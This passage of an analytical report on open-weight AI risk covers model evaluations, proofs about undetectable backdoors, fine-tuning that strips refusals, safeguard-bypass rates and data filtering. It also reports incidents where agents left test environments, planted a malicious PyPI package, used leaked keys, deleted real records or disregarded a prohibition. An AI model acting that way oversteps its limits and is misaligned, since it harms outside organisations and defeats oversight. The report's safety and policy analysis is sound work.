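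None of the publicly known hijacking attacks in CAISI's test worked on GLM-5.2, so a Chinese open-weight model need not have the weakness that CAISI had found in DeepSeek. GLM-5.2 refused most hacking requests that were openly malicious, but it never refused to develop a working attack on a known flaw when the request stated no malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

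The safeguard tests did not compare the models under quite the same conditions. The American models ran with the filters that their developers provide to the public, while CAISI ran GLM-5.2 itself instead of using Z.ai's service. CAISI warns that tests of the service could give different results. The evaluators also left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place. They used the weights to control the test conditions, not to examine the model's internals or see how it would behave after fine-tuning.

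CAISI lacked this control in its next evaluation, when it and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the institutes could run only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted. They had to estimate its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, which made the estimate more uncertain than those for other models.

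### Weights are not source code

A programmer who reads the right part of OpenSSL can see that it fails to check the length of a message, but nobody can tell from reading a hundred billion weights that a model will give bad medical advice. Interpretability tools describe some of a model's activity in human terms, but these descriptions can mislead. Zhong and colleagues found that most of the tools they tested responded mainly to which facts were in the input, not to which ones determined the decision.

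Some hidden mechanisms may be impossible to find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly builds in a backdoor that lets it get any loan approved by making a tiny change to the application, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested. The researchers proved two results about whether the bank could detect the backdoor.

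The first proof covers query-only access and applies to any model. The company adds a mechanism that changes the model's answer only when the input contains a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, finding even one input on which the original and altered models differ would require forging a signature, which cryptographers believe no practical computer program can do. So the bank could test the model for years without noticing the change. The proof doesn't cover a bank that can read the weights and might find the mechanism there.

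The second result holds even for someone who has the complete model, including its weights, and all of the training data, but it applies only to certain simple kinds of model, including networks with a single hidden layer. Training these models begins with random numbers. The company follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data, but chooses starting numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern. Under standard assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard, no efficient method can distinguish the resulting model from one trained with truly random starting numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether this is possible for other popular training methods, so they did not prove that today's large language models can contain backdoors undetectable to someone with the weights.

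A more recent proof, in Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), is more favourable to auditors. It concerns an attacker who can plant a backdoor only by labelling training examples, so that the model learns which inputs should trigger it. If ordinary training can teach the model this rule, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker can learn the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install the backdoor this way. The argument doesn't apply to Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors because they do not enter the model through labels.

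Kaneko's result assumes that the defender already has representative examples of inputs that trigger such a backdoor. The weights don't provide these examples, so an auditor who has the weights may still not find the backdoor. Zhou's challenge to Debian's developers to repair a backdoored network was difficult for the same reason. With the original training data, they could at least have searched for the examples that planted the backdoor.

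If a DeepSeek model answers like one of OpenAI's, outsiders who lack its training data can't tell from its weights whether the company copied the answers on purpose or picked them up from the web. DeepSeek has acknowledged that some web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and says it did not intentionally include such material in the final phase of initial training. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* notes that the company's disclosure does not make clear which data DeepSeek itself collected from the web and which came from existing datasets.

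### Who examines released models

Government institutes, universities, AI companies and small research groups do most of this work. Open weights have clearly helped them. The hidden-behaviour experiments of 2026 used modified versions of models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, which the researchers could train, examine and share without asking the developers for permission.

Few released models get a serious examination. CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models cover DeepSeek's 2025 releases, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and few others. By March 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, had more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen alone (Luong 2026, *Two Loops*). Nobody appears to have counted how many of these have been audited. As with source code, someone has to examine the weights to find anything, and an evaluation of the original model doesn't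 show what somebody later added to a modified version.

Closed models can get even less outside scrutiny after something goes wrong. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

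## What happens to a model's safeguards once anyone can change it?

Anyone who can download a model's weights to examine them can also change them. The developer then loses most of the controls it would have over a hosted model.

| Control over a hosted model | What remains once people have the weights |
|---|---|
| Filter requests and answers | The developer can publish a filter with the model, but users decide whether to run it |
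| Monitor how people use it | Nothing |
| Limit who may use it, and how much | Only the terms of the licence |
| Revoke a customer's access | Nothing |
| Patch a fault | The developer can publish a corrected version, but users decide whether to switch |
| Withdraw the model | The developer can stop offering the download, but existing copies keep working |

Some protections still help once anyone can change a model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out that a published filter can prevent accidental harm, stop unsophisticated misuse, and give other companies something to build into their products. Ending downloads of a dangerous model slows its spread, and a safer replacement can make it obsolete sooner. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can choose to filter and monitor its customers' use.

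None of this stops someone who has a copy of the model and wants to do harm with it. To stop that person, the developer has to rely on whatever safeguards it built into the weights.

### Removing refusals

The main safeguard in a model's weights is its training to refuse certain requests. Further training can cheaply undo this while leaving the model's other abilities largely intact.

In his 2025 talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, counted some 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had fine-tuned expressly to have no safeguards. The count comes from searching for names that people commonly give such models, so it probably includes many near-copies and misses models with other names. It also doesn't measure how much harm people have done with them. More than 100,000 models on the site derive from Qwen alone, so most people who modify a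 model seem to have other aims. But new versions without safeguards appear quickly. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, report that people published hundreds of them for gpt-oss after OpenAI released it in August 2025.

People can also weaken safeguards by accident. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless documents may end up with one that refuses fewer harmful requests than the original did. The company would need to test the model again, since the developer's safety results no longer apply to it.

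### Training a model to resist changes

Researchers have tried to make refusals survive this kind of tampering. Some simulate the attack during training and adjust the weights to make the attack less effective. Others scramble the model's activations whenever it processes dangerous material, so that it can't produce a coherent answer.

Researchers usually measure such a defence by how many steps of hostile fine-tuning it withstands. A step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. Casper and colleagues found that developers often report that their defences resist thousands of steps or more, but the best of these defences hold for only several hundred when other teams test them. Those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

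In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models in the same way, including five with defences of this kind. They tried nine types of tampering on each model, with 40 settings for each type. They graded the models' answers to harmful requests from 0, for no help, to 1, for specific and convincing help. To exclude models that had become compliant but useless, they counted only versions that lost no more than 10% of their score on a general knowledge test.

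Attacks could push every model above 0.74, including all five with defences. Trying many settings mattered because a defence may hold against one version of an attack and fail against a slightly different one. A real attacker can also keep trying different settings without the developer knowing.

### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

A model that refuses to explain something may still contain the information, which is why a little further training can bring it out. With data filtering, developers try to keep the model from learning dangerous material by removing it from the text before training.

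O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with knowledge related to biological weapons. For safety, they measured it with questions on neighbouring subjects that are harmless in themselves. Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for words from a list of suspicious terms. More than 90% of the documents passed and stayed in the training data.
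2. A small AI classifier, which had learned partly from examples labelled by experts, read the remaining documents and removed those it judged dangerous.

A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had flagged, about 8% of the total. Even the two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered or unfiltered text. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense, but no better than guessing on one of the two tests of dangerous biology.

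Next, the researchers fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the missing subject. The filtering held up for as many as 10,000 steps and about 300 million fragments of text, more than ten times as long as the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia articles did not bring the knowledge back, although it quickly broke one of the other defences. This would help a company customise a model without accidentally making it dangerous.

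Filtering failed when the researchers included a passage containing the missing knowledge in the prompt, because the filtered models could find and use the answer. An AI agent that can search the web may therefore make up for some of what its training left out. Adding a defence that scrambles activations stopped the models from using the passage, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right passage could also read it without the model's help. That is a fair point about a single fact, but it is less reassuring if the person needs help to understand and combine many sources.

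Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific facts come from a few documents, while a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a bad request. O'Brien's team also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering and often raised the models' scores on that subject.

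### How much protection is that?

Ten thousand fine-tuning steps is far more than earlier defences withstood, but an attacker could afford many more. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that such a run would cost about $50 in computing.

Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text to train on, and O'Brien and colleagues expect getting that text to be the harder part. The documents they used came from a research project that spent more than $200,000 on datasets and test questions, which cover only harmless neighbouring subjects. Dangerous material may be even harder to collect, and nobody has established how much of it an attacker would need.

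If the protection depends on the removed text being scarce, the developer has a good reason not to publish that text. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld their dataset of the material they filtered out. Withholding it need not conflict with the demand for free training data, because the model never learned from that material. A developer could publish the weights, the code and all the text the model did learn from, and the safeguard would remain. Data filtering is therefore unusual among safeguards because it is compatible with a fully open model.

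### Newer and larger tests

Experiments published in 2026 have improved on the method, mostly with models smaller than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed individual fragments of text instead of whole documents, so that a model could still learn from an otherwise harmless article that contained one medical sentence.

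The researchers' largest filtered model was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing. The effect of filtering grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use it on much larger ones. Filtering made the model slightly worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine that the researchers wanted to keep, but not at unrelated subjects.

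In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. A model with about a billion parameters then needed 2.09 million fragments of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone.

That is a twentyfold improvement, but the starting point was so low that the attack would still be quick. By the rule of thumb used earlier for training compute, it would take the same processor about half a minute instead of two seconds. These numbers are not directly comparable with the 300 million fragments in *Deep Ignorance*, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted medical papers, not how well it answered questions.

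Maiwald and colleagues studied models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Developers usually release such models openly and rely mainly on filtering the training data as a safeguard. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. As in the other experiments, filtering had more effect on larger models and did little harm to performance on other proteins. But fine-tuning the largest model on the missing sequences restored its performance on viral proteins for about $80. They concluded that someone with modest computing power and the relevant data can undo the filtering.

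A different method could spare developers from choosing between a safe model and a useful one. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland et al., 2026) describes a way to train a model so that each kind of sensitive knowledge collects in a separate, removable part. The developer could publish the model without that part and give the complete version only to people it trusts. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, removing the part had nearly the same effect as filtering the training data.

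The models in these experiments are all far smaller than Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. OpenAI did try a milder form of filtering on gpt-oss, roughly halving the text from several biology datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without this reduction. They expected gpt-oss to do worse at biology, but it did about as well as its general ability would predict.

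Halving the data is much weaker than removing it, so this result doesn't refute the smaller experiments. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filter matter a lot, but developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to compare them properly. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences, but warns that researchers still don't know which training material produces which abilities.

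### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

A developer that cannot guarantee its safeguards will survive can still test how dangerous the model would be without them, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had expert staff, specialised data and at least a million dollars for computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They then used OpenAI's own training methods to modify the model as this attacker might.

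They made one version that complied with nearly all harmful requests, and further versions that they also trained to be as capable as possible at biology or hacking. They compared these with o3, a hosted OpenAI model, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

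In OpenAI's biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 on one by a single point and did worse on the rest. In separate tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1. On most tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close to gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that even the altered versions did not reach the High level and that releasing the model would add little to the biological abilities already available in open models. The comparison probably exaggerated what gpt-oss would add, because the researchers did not give the rival models the same hostile training.

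OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes an outside review of the method. OpenAI showed a draft to SecureBio, the AI evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang, who made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. It declined, among others, a recommendation to let the model make several attempts at each task in every test and keep the best. OpenAI expected this to make little difference.

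Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI judged the model by its own internal framework, without external oversight, and against a "moving target". The outside reviewers did improve the tests, but they could only advise. OpenAI chose them, set the level of risk it would accept, and left the final review of the results to its own Safety Advisory Group.

The complaint that the baseline keeps moving is harder to answer. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1. Alibaba and Moonshot then released stronger models during the tests, and OpenAI cited them as evidence that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do. By this standard, each release makes the next one easier to justify, even if nobody tested the earlier model for the same dangers.

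When Casper and colleagues published their review in March 2026, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported testing a maliciously fine-tuned version before release. Özcan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests. The UK AI Security Institute considers audits with full access to the model and filtering of the training data the two most important precautions.

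### Changing a model to repair it

Users can also modify a model to make it safer. OpenAI found that gpt-oss was worse than o4-mini at keeping to its operator's instructions when a user tried to override them. In one test, it resisted 78% of these attempts, compared with 92% for o4-mini. Customers of a hosted model would have to wait for the provider to fix this, but OpenAI points out that gpt-oss users can fine-tune the model to resist the attacks they encounter.

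OpenAI also made it easier for others to add their own safeguards. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and this text can reveal misbehaviour. Training a model not to write anything objectionable there may teach it to hide the misbehaviour. OpenAI avoided such training so that people who run gpt-oss could monitor its reasoning.

Researchers outside Meta have added defences to its Llama models in the same way. Hossain and colleagues tested five defended versions of one Llama model, using weights that the defences' inventors had published. The models could not withstand determined tampering, but that matters much less to a school or clinic that wants a model that refuses more and does not intend to tamper with it.

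A repair to a model that anyone can change reaches only the people who install it, while a company can correct a hosted model for everyone at once. But if the company doesn't consider something a fault, users of the hosted model may never get a repair.

### Censorship is a refusal too

In 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained to answer questions on subjects that China censors. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company identified about 300 censored subjects, collected 40,000 questions about them in several languages, and gathered factual answers to train the model further.

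Perplexity AI reports on its *R1 1776* page that it tested the new model on more than 1,000 sensitive examples, using human and AI judges, and found it as good at mathematics and reasoning as the original. *R1dacted* (2025), an academic study of R1's censorship, likewise describes R1 1776 as free of the restrictions and equal in reasoning. But Perplexity did not disclose exactly where its answers came from, so users have to trust its choice of sources or test the model themselves.

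Perplexity modified R1 with the same kind of technique that OpenAI's researchers used to make gpt-oss comply with harmful requests. Both teams trained a finished model further so that it would answer questions its developer had taught it to avoid, then checked that it could still reason. They chose different questions for different reasons, but Freedom 1 covers both changes.

The two kinds of refusal can still be separate inside a model. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) compared the activation patterns associated with politically sensitive content and with harmful requests. In four of the five models, including ones from DeepSeek and Alibaba, the two patterns were almost unrelated. In the fifth, Z.ai's GLM, they partly overlapped. So it may often be possible to remove a model's censorship without weakening its refusals of dangerous requests, although someone would have to test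 each modified model to be sure.

This separation doesn't help a developer who wants to allow one change and prevent the other. A training method that made refusals permanent would preserve whatever refusals the developer had chosen. DeepSeek could have used such a method to stop Perplexity from removing the censorship.

Data filtering is generally less useful for censoring history than for withholding knowledge of weapons, because it gives the most protection when the missing information is hard to find elsewhere. DeepSeek could have removed every mention of the Tiananmen Square protests from its training data, but people outside China could easily find accurate histories and train the model on them, or put the facts in a prompt. Reliable instructions for making a biological weapon are much harder to find.

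## How much harm does open release add?

Removing a model's refusals doesn't by itself hurt anyone. How much harm the release adds depends on what the same person could have done anyway with a search engine, older software or a hosted model whose filters they had got past. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this difference marginal risk. A model that repeats what Wikipedia says about a dangerous virus adds nothing to the danger, however alarming its answers look. To estimate marginal risk for a particular kind of misuse, they recommend six steps:

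1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the defences people already have, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm in spite of those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

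They applied these steps to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. On their own, those six did not show that open models had made anything worse, though they weren't necessarily wrong. Some of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or distribute open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. But the steps don't favour either side, since critics of open release can use them too.

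The method doesn't weigh the harm of a release against its benefits, and it can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of. Evaluators also rarely use it. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most evaluations in 2026 still did not systematically compare a model with the tools people already had.

### A worked example

In its simplest form, the calculation is:

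added harm = attempts × rise in the chance of success × harm per success

All the numbers in this example are invented. Criminals try to break into 1,000 small companies a year, and each success costs the victim $100,000. 2% of attempts succeed with older tools, and 5% succeed with an open-weight model that no longer refuses anything. The release therefore adds 30 break-ins and $3 million of harm a year.

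Now suppose that criminals get past a hosted model's safeguards half the time, and that it then helps them as much as the open model would. Even without the release, 3.5% of attempts would succeed, so the release adds only 15 break-ins.

Defenders can download the model too. If companies use it to find and fix their own weaknesses, and only 3% of attempts succeed as a result, the release prevents five break-ins a year. But a cheap model may also attract more criminals. If attempts double, 60 succeed each year, 25 more than without the release.

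| Assumptions (each row adds one) | Successes without release | Successes with release | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models give criminals no help | 20 | 50 | $3 million |
| Closed models help half the time | 35 | 50 | $1.5 million |
| Defenders use the open model | 35 | 30 | −$0.5 million |
| Attempts double | 35 | 60 | $2.5 million |

People who disagree about open release are often assuming different rows of this table. Evidence rarely fills in a whole row. Testing what a model can do helps estimate the chance of success, and testing what closed models refuse helps estimate how much they leak. Incident counts show harm that happened, but usually not whether it would have happened without the model.

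### How far do open models trail at hacking?

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software vulnerabilities. They knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used an open model for this, and attackers had long had other automated tools. They also doubted that providers of closed models could reliably prevent it, because a request to find a flaw looks much the same whether it comes from a program's owner or an attacker. But their judgement assumed that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers.

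In its July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that leading open-weight models perform like the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

This estimate comes from tests, not real attacks. In one set, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out what a program does from its executable. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. In the other set, models carried out long attacks on simulated networks. One attack required 32 steps on a network of about 20 machines, which AISI thought would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

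The simulated networks had no active defenders, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-guarded company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. They were also cheaper. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. Lower prices could lead to more attempts even if the chance of success stayed the same.

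A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights came out in July, outperformed GLM-5.2 in CAISI's exploit tests. But in a joint British and American test it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American systems.

Open and closed models also differ in what they refuse to do. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes tests in which SaferAI, a non-profit, found the open model GLM-5.2 only a few months behind two leading closed models on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. In the worked example, this evidence favours the first row over the second, at least for attackers who don't try to get around a refusal.

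### The dispute over GLM-5.3

AISI cautioned that its estimate did not predict when open models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which was a major advance in AI hacking when Anthropic announced it in April 2026. An open-weight model matched Mythos Preview on one important test in about five months.

That model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai deliberately trained it to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. It scored 84.5%, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known vulnerabilities.

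Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August but held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had previously publicly given safety as its reason for such a delay. The company then released the weights under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The model has 320 billion parameters, which take up 160 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Four rented 80-gigabyte processors could run it for about $8 an hour.

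Anthropic's own tests, published on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), showed that GLM-5.3 could build complete, working exploits on its own. It did so in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), compared with 56 (14%) for Mythos Preview, according to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026). That difference is small enough to be chance. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards switched on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release significantly increased the abilities available to malicious hackers, though they accepted that it could also help defenders.

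The bypass rates matter less than they seem to. They are relevant to people who use Z.ai's hosted service and to amateurs who download the model but don't know how to alter it. A competent criminal can train the refusals away, so stronger refusals might not have delayed that person for long. The exploit results matter more because nobody can take back the ability they show.

The security company Irregular tested the model on whole attacks instead of single exploits. Pogorelec (2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*) reports that the model refused none of the 13 scenarios and completed three at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but closed models had begun to show similar progress with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. By this measure, open-weight models lagged closed ones by about eight months.

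Irregular also found that some of GLM-5.3's apparent skill came from memory. The company planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model drew on code it had memorized in training, which can reveal the planted changes. Closed models do this too. Tests on public code may exaggerate how well a model would do on software it has never seen.

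Anthropic has a commercial interest here, because it sells access to closed models and loses business when customers switch to open ones. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) contrasts the caution of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with the view of Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models. Nvidia has an interest too, since it sells the processors that people need to run their own copies. The blogger jyn acknowledges Anthropic's financial motive but thinks the company is right about GLM-5.3. CAISI had reached a similar conclusion about the model's abilities twelve days before Anthropic's report, calling it the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

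Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, made a more serious objection. On 6 October he pointed out that the weights had been public for more than a month and nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to them. Blanco reports that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of an immediate disaster, but it is little evidence of whether smaller attacks have happened. A criminal who runs a private copy leaves no account or logs for the developer to find, and investigators may never learn which model wrote a piece of malicious code.

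By the end of the month Lambert was less sure. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he reconsidered his position after "Black October", a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures that included flaws in widely used software such as GitLab. He also mentioned reports that the people who respond to cyberattacks were under strain, though he thought this might mean the system was working. The disclosures are evidence that AI is changing security, but they are weak evidence about open models, because a disclosed flaw isn't an attack and closed models can find flaws too.

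Joshua Saxe, who used to lead Meta's testing of AI hacking abilities, predicted to ChinaTalk that states would train open-weight models such as GLM and Kimi further and turn them into powerful cyber weapons, although he thought AI had so far favoured defenders. But states with large hacking agencies are the attackers most likely to manage without an open-weight model, so open release may add more risk from criminal gangs that could never have trained their own. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the debate should move beyond ways of keeping the best models from attackers.

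### Sexual images

The evidence from incidents is strongest for sexual images made without the subject's consent. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models already added considerable risk here and that good defences would be hard to find.

People made such images with Photoshop and simpler face-swapping tools long before open image generators existed. One bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open image generators made it easier to target a particular person. Someone with a few technical skills can fine-tune a model to depict an individual and share that model with people who have no such skills. Many of these models run on an ordinary laptop or even a phone, so users don't need an account that a company could close.

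The same is true of synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Casper and colleagues found that modified open-weight generators have become the most common tools for making them. Providers of closed image generators can block most requests for such images and report the users responsible, so the closed baseline is low and open release accounts for much of the harm.

But a new release doesn't necessarily add as much harm as the earlier ones did. The existing generators will keep working whatever developers do next, so another model of the same quality would give abusers little they don't already have. A model that produced much more realistic video would give them something new. For the existing models, Kapoor and colleagues put more hope in acting against distribution, for example by removing the images and the model versions tailored to make them, though this can't reach every private or encrypted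 channel.

### Terrorism

In 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of the internet, published a pilot test of 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. It sent each request once, with no follow-up and no attempt to get around a refusal, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. About a third gave real help with making a weapon or planning an attack, beyond what an ordinary search would provide.

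The models' compliance often depended on what users said about themselves. They complied 17% of the time when users stated a harmful purpose and 42% of the time when users claimed to be researchers, although the technical content was the same. In total, 15% of responses contained a warning that the request was dangerous, followed by an answer to it.

Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest, with the Chinese developer MiniMax close behind, so the results did not divide neatly between open and closed models. Two other models in the test, whose safety training somebody had removed, complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Falcon3's users can remove its safety training too because its weights are open, whereas someone who wants Claude's help with such requests has to get past its safeguards.

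Tech Against Terrorism has also recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which people used AI as a practical assistant. These cases involved at least 11 tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. The totals don't separate open models from closed ones, and some of the attackers might have gone ahead without AI, so the cases are better evidence that terrorists use AI than that open release has made terrorism worse.

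Sceptics argue that terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple and easy to get, and that AI mainly makes them more efficient rather than giving them new abilities. Tech Against Terrorism replies that a model that runs on a private computer and doesn't refuse requests fits that description well. It also thinks the usual comparison with a search engine leaves out the effect of a long conversation, in which a model can correct mistakes, settle doubts and encourage someone who is becoming radicalised. This effect is plausible, but a pilot that sent only single requests couldn't measure it.

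### Biological weapons

The evidence for biology consists of tests and forecasts. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found language models did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. They also suggest that information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker would still have to obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work.

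Models have improved a great deal since then. In SaferAI's 2026 tests, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models in biology and answered every question that could have served either research or a weapon. CAISI also found that it answered sensitive biological questions more readily than American models did. When OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as it could, the resulting model barely exceeded what other open models could already do. These tests measure what information a model can and will provide, not whether a novice with the model's help would succeed in a laboratory.

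Even a good experiment with volunteers might not settle the matter, because a very small rise in the chance of success could outweigh everything else in the calculation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten groups attempt a biological attack, that an open model raises each one's chance of success by one in 10,000, and that a success would kill a million people. The expected harm is:

10 × 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 deaths

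A trial with a few hundred participants couldn't detect such a small rise. People who accept the risk therefore have to rely on a judgement about how hard the laboratory work is, while those who don't have to guess how much a model helps. This uncertainty is a good reason to treat biology separately from hacking, where failed predictions are easier to notice and mistakes are usually less deadly.

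### Closed models have broken into other people's systems

A fair comparison includes the harm closed models do. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had left test environments and attacked real organisations. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Anthropic describes four incidents, all in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models were running without the hacking safeguards that Anthropic includes in the versions its customers use.

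In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. It got onto the internet, registered an account with PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked passwords or keys that the model then used to get into a real security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

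Anthropic at first thought these were mainly operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had misread the evidence in ways that let them continue. When it recreated such a situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames faulty test environments and argues that companies could have prevented the failures by following years-old cybersecurity standards. Both explanations can be right. Proper isolation would have kept the models off the internet, but they shouldn't have attacked real companies once they got there.

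So keeping a model closed does not eliminate its harm. Its developer may run it without safeguards, and outsiders depend on that developer to discover and disclose what happened. Anthropic missed the earliest incident, from January 2026, in its first search and found it only in August.

Still, Anthropic was able to search roughly 481 million records of its models' activity, notify the victims, and test which of its monitors would have stopped the attacks. Nobody could search all the private copies of an open-weight model this way, and open models can be reckless too. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular had forbidden it to. A company that gives such a model access to its systems has to provide its own monitoring.

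### If a release turns out to be a mistake

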